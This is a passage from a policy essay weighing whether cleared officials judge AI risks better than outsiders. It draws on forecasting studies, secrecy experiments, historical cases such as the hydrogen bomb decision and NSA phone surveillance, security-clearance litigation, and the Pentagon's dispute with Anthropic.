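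The five Senate Democrats who wrote on 3 August were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Warner. Schiff's office published their nine questions, which they wanted answered within 30 days. They asked about the standards for restricting a model, which agencies did what, and how a company could appeal a decision or offer evidence against it. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority. Another question was about changes to models that officials had requested informally, perhaps under threat of export controls, and whether anyone was keeping records of these requests.

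The senators had practical reasons to want an unclassified reply. They argued that developers, customers and allied governments would plan around American models, or switch to Chinese ones, if officials could cut off access under rules nobody had seen. A secret answer could not have reassured them. The senators also wanted to work with the administration on a law, and members can hardly debate a bill in public if its main terms are classified. Details of a particular flaw or source could go in the annex.

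Warner's signature is the most telling. He is vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, as his office noted when it released the letter as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), and the director of the NSA had briefed him personally. Officials may not have told him the standards, or they may have told him and he wanted an answer he could repeat publicly. Neither possibility supports the argument that citizens need not worry because people like Warner are informed.

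An unclassified reply would still have had a weakness, because officials would have written both halves. In 2002 Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the CIA for a public version of the Iraq estimate. The agency published one within days, without the dissenting opinions. Graham had read the classified original and voted against the war, but he could not publish what the CIA had left out.

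Two more letters followed. On 24 September Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Gold (2026), in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, reported that Young wanted the National Security Council to hold formal discussions with AI developers and cyber experts, and warned of attacks on hospitals and electric grids. Young was asking officials to listen to more experts, not to tell Congress more. President Trump and six AI companies signed their safety accord five days later, but its reported terms did not include such talks.

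*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in early October two Democratic senators asked administration officials how far the industry had influenced the framework. Their question was reasonable, because some of the largest companies had commented on a draft that almost no legislator could have read in public.

Officials may have answered some of these letters privately, but they did not publish the framework, which was the main subject of the August and October letters. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed who had access to it among the unknowns. At the end of that month, the government refused to give it to Protect Democracy. A letter from a senator has no more legal force than one from a campaign group. A committee can issue a subpoena, but it normally needs the support of the majority party,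 which in 2026 was the President's.

### Wyden and Udall on secret surveillance law

Some members of Congress know classified information but can do little with it. In May 2011 the Senate was debating whether to renew parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado, both Democrats on the Intelligence Committee, warned that the government had secretly interpreted the law in a way the public would not expect. When Americans found out, Wyden said, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

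They could not say what the interpretation was. The NSA was using the law to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The Senate renewed the law by 72 votes to 23.

Some House members voted on the renewal without having received the classified explanation. The Justice Department had prepared a document for all members of Congress describing the programme, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House and offered briefings instead. New members who did not know what to ask could easily have missed what the programme involved.

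At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before, and it gave him a chance to correct his answer afterwards. Clapper did not correct it publicly until after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme that June. A court and a federal watchdog could review the programme in the open only after the leak.

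Wyden would probably not have gone to prison for describing the programme on the Senate floor. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can punish or even expel its own members, and it has told its Ethics Committee to investigate leaks from the Intelligence Committee. Wyden could have lost his seat on the Intelligence Committee, and with it his access to information about what the NSA did next.

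Senators also have a lawful way to release information. The Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose it, and if the President objects, the full Senate can decide. To use this route, Wyden and Udall would have had to persuade a majority of their colleagues, most of whom supported the programme.

A senator who thought the NSA had set its AI threshold too high would face the same choice. She could say that the threshold would alarm Americans, which would help a group like Protect Democracy decide what to request next, but she could not reveal the threshold or show Cole the figures so that he could check whether she had misread them.

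The case for relying on legislators is weakest on freedom to speak. Wyden and Udall turned out to be right that the public would object, but no outsider could have known that in 2011. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired their committee and had seen the same material, defended the programme. Voters heard informed senators of the same party contradict each other, and had little basis for choosing between them except whom they already trusted.

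## Whether people with secret information judge better

Ron Wyden and Dianne Feinstein saw the same secret material and drew opposite conclusions about the NSA's collection of telephone records. A clearance therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment, but it might still improve judgment on average, since people who know more usually judge better. A clearance might also lead other people to defer to its holder's judgment when it is no better than their own. Researchers have studied accuracy mainly through forecasting contests, and deference through psychology experiments.

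### The classified prediction market

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares in future events. If a share will be worth 100 points if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by June, and nothing otherwise, a trading price of 60 points means the traders' combined estimate of the chance is about 60%. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the classified market before its funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

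From 2010 to 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid university teams to compete at forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its volunteers came from the general public and had no access to secrets. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) gives example questions about oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

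Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, worked with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten to compare the two groups. They used 139 questions that both groups had answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, and measured accuracy with the Brier score.

A Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave an event a 60% chance scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Some versions add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score but doesn't change the percentage difference between scores.

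Goldstein's team averaged scores over every day a question was open, so being right early improved a group's score. If a group's forecast stood at 60% for 50 days and at 90% for the next 50, and the event then happened, the group would score 0.085.

The classified market's average score was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the Good Judgment Project's best method (lower scores are more accurate). Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, put the project's advantage at 34.7%.

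A simpler version of this result became famous. In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top amateur forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed by then, so Ignatius had probably seen partial or earlier results. The winning method pooled a few dozen "superforecasters", the project's top 2%, with thousands of ordinary volunteers. Many people took the finding to be about superforecasters alone, but Goldstein's team did not test them separately.

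### How much the method explains

Much of the gap came from different ways of combining forecasts. The classified market combined its traders' views through a price. Good Judgment's best method used the volunteers' own probabilities, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 100%.

That last step makes sense if people hold different evidence. Suppose five people each have a different reason for thinking an event 70% likely. Someone who knew all five reasons would probably be more confident than any of them, so the step might raise the forecast to 85%. If the event happens, the score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.72, so the step helps only if the crowd usually leans toward the correct outcome. The agencies could have applied the same arithmetic to their own analysts' forecasts.

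Goldstein's team also tried other ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts, with much less impressive results.

| Method used for the uncleared forecasters | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Best weighting method | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because both groups used a market. Misha Yagudin and colleagues at the consultancy Arb concluded from it that the two groups performed about equally well (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022). The 10% figure comes from *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), which two people from Arb wrote, so the two sources are not independent. Goldstein's team picked the best weighting method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within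 2% of it.

A year later, Good Judgment ran a market for superforecasters alone, which did about as well as the best weighting method. This suggests that a market of highly skilled outsiders might have beaten the analysts too, but the inference relies on comparing groups across two different sets of questions.

Not everyone in the classified market had useful secrets. People with clearances can see only the secrets they need for their work, and traders chose their own questions. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a paper on government forecasting, pointed out in reply to Arb that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. The study therefore compared people with and without clearances, and could not isolate the effect of reading a relevant secret.

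Another experiment came closer to doing that. Five experienced analysts gave their own probabilities for 99 forecasts from 41 sensitive intelligence reports, then read the reports and gave their probabilities again. Their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. However, these analysts already worked with classified material, so they may have learned less from the reports than Cole, the university researcher without a clearance, would have.

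The classified market also did better than the reports on these questions, even though people with clearances had produced both. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected to drawing firm conclusions from this. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", which the five readers had to turn into numbers. Readers who were better forecasters also tended to derive more accurate numbers from the reports, so the experiment may partly have measured the readers' skill.

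Other evidence is more favorable to the agencies. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. An article in Policy Options described the result as grounds for "cautious optimism". No outsiders answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether access to secrets made the forecasts accurate.

Secret information clearly seems to have helped in judging the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. According to the Institute for Progress, American intelligence called the risk "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance of an invasion above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

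### From world politics to AI tests

The Ukraine example suggests that secret information helps most when it bears directly on the question. Knowing about military preparations and intercepted orders helps a lot in predicting an invasion in the next few weeks, but hardly at all in predicting who will lead Zimbabwe next year.

A classified AI result can be even closer to the answer. Suppose someone asks whether Tern 5, the invented model, can complete more than 25 of the NSA's 50 break-in tasks. Rivera, the cleared contractor, has read that it completed 31. Cole might put the chance at 60% after studying the company's published tests, but he couldn't match her accuracy however skilled he was at forecasting.

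Now suppose the question is whether criminals will use Tern 5 to shut down a hospital within six months of its release. Rivera's information still helps, but the answer also depends on how fast hospitals repair their software, what criminals can already do without the model, and whether they will switch to it. Cole may know more than Rivera about some of these. This question resembles the ones in the tournament, where access to secrets gave no clear advantage. Officials have to answer a similar question whenever they decide whether to delay a model.

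The tournament may still be a poor guide to AI, where technical knowledge could matter more. Arb suggested, with only 40% confidence, that looking for machine-learning specialists who enjoy forecasting might be better than relying on generalists. That is a reason to want specialists, many of whom have no clearance.

The tournament's questions were also answered within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. But if officials delay a model and nothing bad happens, they can't easily tell whether they prevented an attack or worried about nothing. A cleared assessor could make such decisions for years and become more confident without getting better at them.

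### What the word "secret" does to readers

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first of its three experiments, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

In the second experiment, participants read two real government papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. The papers argued different sides of whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, according to *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' article in The New York Times. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified and which as always public. Participants tended to rate the paper described as formerly classified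 as more accurate and better reasoned.

The third experiment used a single National Security Council document about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Participants who thought it had been secret rated it more highly than those who thought it had always been public, and they also thought the council's decision based on it was wiser.

Valuing secret information more highly can be reasonable, because governments spend a great deal to obtain some secrets and officials may write more candidly when they don't expect the public to read the result. But the participants could read the text and judge its argument for themselves. Once someone has read a document, its content should matter much more than its former classification.

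The participants were ordinary readers, and the experiments show the direction of the effect more clearly than how often it would change an official's decision. Cleared officials might be less impressed by classified reports because they have read plenty of poor ones, or more impressed because their careers depend on them. Most of the evidence comes from this one team, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the experiments with officials.

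Results from experiments on related subjects are more mixed. Two survey experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) supported the idea that anonymous official statements about military action can make people favor it more, because they infer that the policy is succeeding. But *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that respondents generally disliked secret talks and objected more when governments used secrecy to avoid criticism at home.

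People may therefore distrust a secret process but still give secret information too much weight. This could help officials in arguments about AI. A senator who opposes the secrecy of the NSA's tests might still find a page about Tern 5 more persuasive if it were marked "Secret" than if it appeared on a company's website.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

While the experiments dealt with how people respond to a secret label, Daniel Ellsberg described what happens to people who read secrets every day. His memoir, *Secrets*, recounts a conversation he had in late 1968 with Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon.

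Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger that new clearances would first exhilarate him and then make him feel foolish for all he had written without them. Soon, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would think people without the clearances were fools. After two or three years he would notice that secret reports are often wrong and leave a great deal out, but by then he would have lost the habit of listening to people who hadn't read them.

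Ellsberg thought this happened because a cleared official keeps wondering whether the other person would give the same advice if they knew the secrets, which is so tiring that the official eventually stops doing it. "You'll become incapable of learning from most people in the world," he warned in a passage reprinted in Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010). He added that officials start to manage what outsiders believe, because they have to hide what they know.

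This is one man's testimony, published more than 30 years after the conversation. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers in the meantime and had reasons to think badly of secrecy. But he also said he had seen the change in himself, and his explanation is plausible. If Cole told an NSA official that a threshold was too low, the official might stop listening as soon as Cole said something the classified results contradicted, even if the rest of the argument didn't depend on those results.

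The cleared members of the 1996 cryptography committee seem to have avoided the habit, perhaps because they had other careers to return to. Ellsberg, by contrast, was describing people who spend years surrounded by colleagues with the same access.

### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice.

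Eight cleared advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and the others included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi and Harvard's president, James Conant. General Advisory Committee (1949) records that they met the State Department's counsellor, the commission's intelligence specialist, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military officials. They also consulted the commissioners and heard from the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber.

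Edward Teller, the bomb's leading scientific advocate, did not attend. Glenn Seaborg, the committee's ninth member, was absent because he was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from it. The committee did not hear from churches, foreign governments or scientists without clearances. Most people outside the government did not know there was a decision to make.

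All eight advised against an all-out effort to build the weapon, although they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six thought the United States should never build it, because its destructive power made it a potential instrument of genocide. Fermi and Rabi called it evil "considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it.

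The commissioners were divided. In their memorandum to President Truman, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they said the matter could not be settled within the commission. Truman decided to go ahead and announced his decision on 31 January 1950. Several prominent physicists publicly called for a promise never to use the bomb first, but only after that announcement.

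The committee's technical estimate was good. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952, using a design that nobody had thought of in 1949. The committee had less basis for predicting how the Soviet Union would respond to American restraint. The most important secrets for that prediction were Soviet, and American clearances gave no access to them. The members did not know that Soviet physicists had been working on their own hydrogen bomb since at least 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of those physicists, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen restraint as a trick or a weakness.

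Herbert York, a former director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, nevertheless defended the advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975). He argued that the United States could safely have waited, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly if the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb first. He could make this case publicly because the government had released almost the whole report the year before, a quarter of a century after the decision.

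Teller, Oppenheimer and the commissioners on each side all had clearances, and their disagreements were mostly about morality and Soviet intentions. Secret data could not settle the moral question and did little to settle the question of Soviet intentions. The committee seems to have recognised that other people had a stake in the answer, because it recommended declassifying enough for a public statement of policy, which would have described the scale of the destruction but not how to set off the explosion.

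The case is also evidence that cleared advisers don't simply tell officials what they want to hear, since these eight opposed a weapon that the military wanted. Oppenheimer later lost his clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was among the matters raised against him.

### The Oversight Board and the telephone records

After Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, officials defended the NSA's telephone records programme by citing secret successes. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June that surveillance programmes had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist events. That figure covered both the telephone records programme and a separate one aimed at foreigners' communications. By October he had conceded that the telephone records had mattered in only one or perhaps two of the cases.

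The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the claims. Its five members had clearances and a legal right to agency records but did not work for the NSA. They received classified briefings, studied the individual cases and published their report in January 2014.

| Claim by officials | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 terrorist events | About a dozen cases involved the telephone records, and in none involving a threat to the United States had the programme made "a concrete difference" to an investigation's outcome |
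| The records could reveal unknown terrorists | The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect in seven years, a man in San Diego who sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack |
| The programme could have exposed a hijacker living in San Diego before September 2001 | The main failure was that agencies did not share what they knew, and investigators could have got the relevant records without collecting everyone's |
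| The Patriot Act authorised the programme | Three of the five members concluded that it did not |

The two members who disagreed about the law, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, had access to the same evidence as the majority but also opposed ending the programme. They thought the majority had undervalued its uses, such as quickly establishing that a foreign plot had no American connection. Judges on the secret surveillance court had also repeatedly approved the programme, after hearing only the government's side.

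Outsiders had already reached a similar conclusion about the programme's usefulness. Ten days before the Board's report, Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, published an analysis of 225 terrorism cases based mostly on public records. They found that the telephone programme played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the investigations.

The Board's access was valuable mainly because officials couldn't dismiss its conclusions, as they could Bergen's, by saying it hadn't seen their secret successes. In 2020 a federal appeals court also read the classified evidence in the San Diego case, and wrote that the record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's importance.

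A comparable body for AI could check whether the government's secret evidence supports a claim such as Senator Warner's about Mythos. Its members would need clearances and the same right to see files that the Board has. Without that right, the NSA could show them only the best examples.

### Comparing AI assessors

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of cleared and uncleared people assessing the same AI models, so the forecasting studies and historical cases are substitutes for one. Officials could run such a comparison fairly cheaply.

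Officials could recruit 40 AI specialists with clearances and randomly choose 20 to see the classified results for each new model. All 40 would read the public evidence and answer the same questions, such as whether independent researchers will show within 90 days of release that the model can break into a typical company network. Officials would seal the answers and score them later. Because the choice would be random, a consistent difference in accuracy between the groups would show how much the secret information helped.

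A third group, of people like Cole without clearances, could answer the same questions. If they did as well as the cleared specialists who had not seen the results, the government would have less reason to think that its vetting also selects better judges. With five questions about each of ten models, the experiment would have 50 questions, compared with 139 in the study by Goldstein's team. It could detect a large advantage but might miss a small one.

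Many insiders might welcome outside forecasters. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about the classified market, and 18 gave an opinion on where future forecasting should take place. Nine preferred an unclassified system, six wanted both and three wanted a classified system alone. The researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the interviewees were probably more enthusiastic about forecasting than their coworkers.

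The agencies have been less keen to track their accuracy. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, complained that American intelligence did not systematically check its own estimates. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the classified prediction market only 10 to 20 times in total. Another suspected that middle managers were worried about a system that would record when they had been wrong.

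## Whether clearances and contracts can be used to punish dissent

Outsiders who check the government's AI tests would depend on the government for permission to continue. Suppose Rivera, the contractor with a clearance, decides that the NSA has set its threshold too high and publishes an article saying so, using only unclassified facts. The agency can withdraw her clearance, and she would probably lose her job. It can instead end its contract with her employer, whose managers will know why. It can also delay or cut her next article through prepublication review. Officials need these powers for ordinary reasons, such as removing a careless employee or replacing a poor supplier. But someone in Rivera's position would want to know what happens if officials use them because she criticized the agency.

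### What courts can review

The Supreme Court set the main rule in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan's labouring job at a submarine base in Washington State required a clearance. The Navy refused him one, citing criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and a drinking problem, and he lost the job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

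The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not review whether the Navy had judged Egan correctly. Granting a clearance means predicting how someone will behave with secrets, and the justices left that prediction to the executive branch. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one and followed its procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to less sensitive work.

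Egan did not claim that the Navy was punishing him for his opinions, so the Court didn't have to decide what happens when someone does. Lower courts have since disagreed on that question. They have allowed some claims about conduct connected to a clearance decision. In 2012, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that an FBI employee might sue over colleagues' reports to security officials if the colleagues had made them out of spite and knew they were false, but that he could not sue over the officials' decision. Courts can also make agencies follow their own rules. In July 2026 another appeals court upheld an order requiring that intelligence officers who were dismissed over their work on diversity programmes be allowed to appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*.

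The justices also said their rule held "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has done so for whistleblowers. Since 2014, a federal law has barred agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. But employees have to complain within the executive branch, because the law gives them no right to go to court. The law also does not protect an article like Rivera's.

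### The suit over Mark Zaid's clearance

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer, has spent his career representing intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including one whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump ordered every agency head to revoke the clearances of Zaid and other named people, and Zaid sued. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) names Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden among the others.

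On 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali describing the case as "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025) notes that the ruling did not apply to the other 14 people.

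The government appealed in January. It promised to obey the order in the meantime but left open the possibility that agencies might revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. Its main argument is that the Constitution lets only the executive branch decide who sees secrets, and that judges may not second-guess those decisions (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026)). When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on 14 May 2026, a government lawyer said he thought courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason was the person's race or religion, or a refusal to pay the President a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

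The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said in August that he would sue to get his own clearance back, according to Newsday's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

If the government wins, a president could remove every critic from a cleared panel on AI, and only Congress or the voters could do anything about it. If Zaid wins, critics may still have little protection. He had unusually good evidence because the President had published a list with his name on it. An official who wanted to remove Rivera could avoid leaving such evidence by finding that she no longer needed access for her work, and the 1995 rules allow no appeal against that finding.

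### Oppenheimer's hearing

In the best-known case of a scientist losing a clearance, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission sent J. Robert Oppenheimer a letter of charges in December 1953. Nearly all of the charges concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and the false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion of passing information to the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had argued against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and had discouraged other scientists from working on it after Truman decided to go ahead.

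A three-man board heard the case in private over about four weeks in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances, so they had to leave the room when classified evidence came up, while the commission's lawyer stayed. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

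The board found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen who had kept secrets well, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. One of the majority's reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which it called disturbing enough to raise a doubt about his future part in the defence programme. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June, but based their decision on his associations and defects of character, and denied that his opinions about the bomb had counted.

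Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and a fair-minded official might have hesitated to clear him. But the commission knew most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The difference in 1954 was that he had opposed a weapon many powerful people wanted, and one of them, Lewis Strauss, now chaired the commission.

In December 2022, 55 years after Robert Oppenheimer's death, energy secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the commission had broken its own regulations and that evidence of bias and unfairness in the process had continued to emerge. She didn't rule on whether he had deserved the clearance.

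Granholm could do this because the hearing had left a transcript of nearly a thousand pages. Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and his contract was due to expire the day after the commissioners voted. His friend Isidor Rabi told the board that if the government didn't want his advice, "you don't consult him, period". If Strauss had done that, he would still have got rid of Oppenheimer's advice, but there would have been no charges and no decision to reverse.

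### The Krebs order

Chris Krebs ran CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, until November 2020, when Trump dismissed him for publicly calling that month's election secure. By 2025 he was an executive at SentinelOne, which sells AI-based security software. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs still had and to investigate his time in government. He also told them to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, naming SentinelOne, pending a review of whether those clearances served the national interest.

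Nobody had accused Krebs's colleagues of anything. SentinelOne said fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it did not expect much effect on its business, though its share price fell. Krebs resigned a week later, saying this was his fight, not the company's.

The order did limited damage to a firm that size. A similar order would do more harm to Tern, the invented start-up with a model under review. If Tern had three employees with clearances and hired an outspoken critic of the NSA as a fourth, the order would leave nobody able to read the reasons for a decision about its own model. A careful manager would foresee this and not hire the critic, so the government would never have to issue the order.

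### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also put pressure on a company through its contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history of the largest such dispute in AI, most of which both sides accept. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

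In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of its restrictions. The following January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, required similar wording in AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and some kinds of surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

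On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that the company is essential to it.

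Anthropic refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the armed forces. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic's facility clearance did not protect it, because he was using purchasing rules. In May the Pentagon approved a group of AI companies for its classified networks, but not Anthropic.

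The Pentagon's basic reason is respectable. Elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the country fights, and a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations takes some of that decision away from them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk assessment, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions. He also said one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this with the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael feared the company might disable its software in the middle of a war.

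The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two restrictions would barely have limited the department, but it would still have objected to a company writing them.

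Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects that commanders cannot base plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it hardly explains why a firm that makes tyres for army trucks should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

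### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over one law and in Washington over the other, and got opposite results.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| What the law covers | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
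| Whether Anthropic fits | No | Yes, however good its motives |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to reply | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Lin struck down the designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

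The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws. Judge Katsas had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts also reviewed different actions, and the Washington judges considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

They also disagreed about why the government had acted, which is the question that matters for dissent. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a part of his opinion that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. In his account, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since it was founded, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. Amodei published a long essay on limits to AI weapons in January 2026, and the talks continued. The department acted only when the company rejected the term, and he thought Hegseth's insults, such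 as "sanctimonious rhetoric", did not change that.

Lin gave more weight to what officials had written. One reason listed in Michael's assessment was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here", which would be an odd thing to tell a company he suspected of sabotage. The government had also stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The company cannot change or switch off a deployed model, or see what officials ask it. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, and that Anthropic would train those too.

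Katsas is persuasive about what started the quarrel, but Lin's evidence better explains why the response was so broad than his timeline does. An official who merely disliked a contract term could have let the contract go, as Lin said the Pentagon was entirely free to do.

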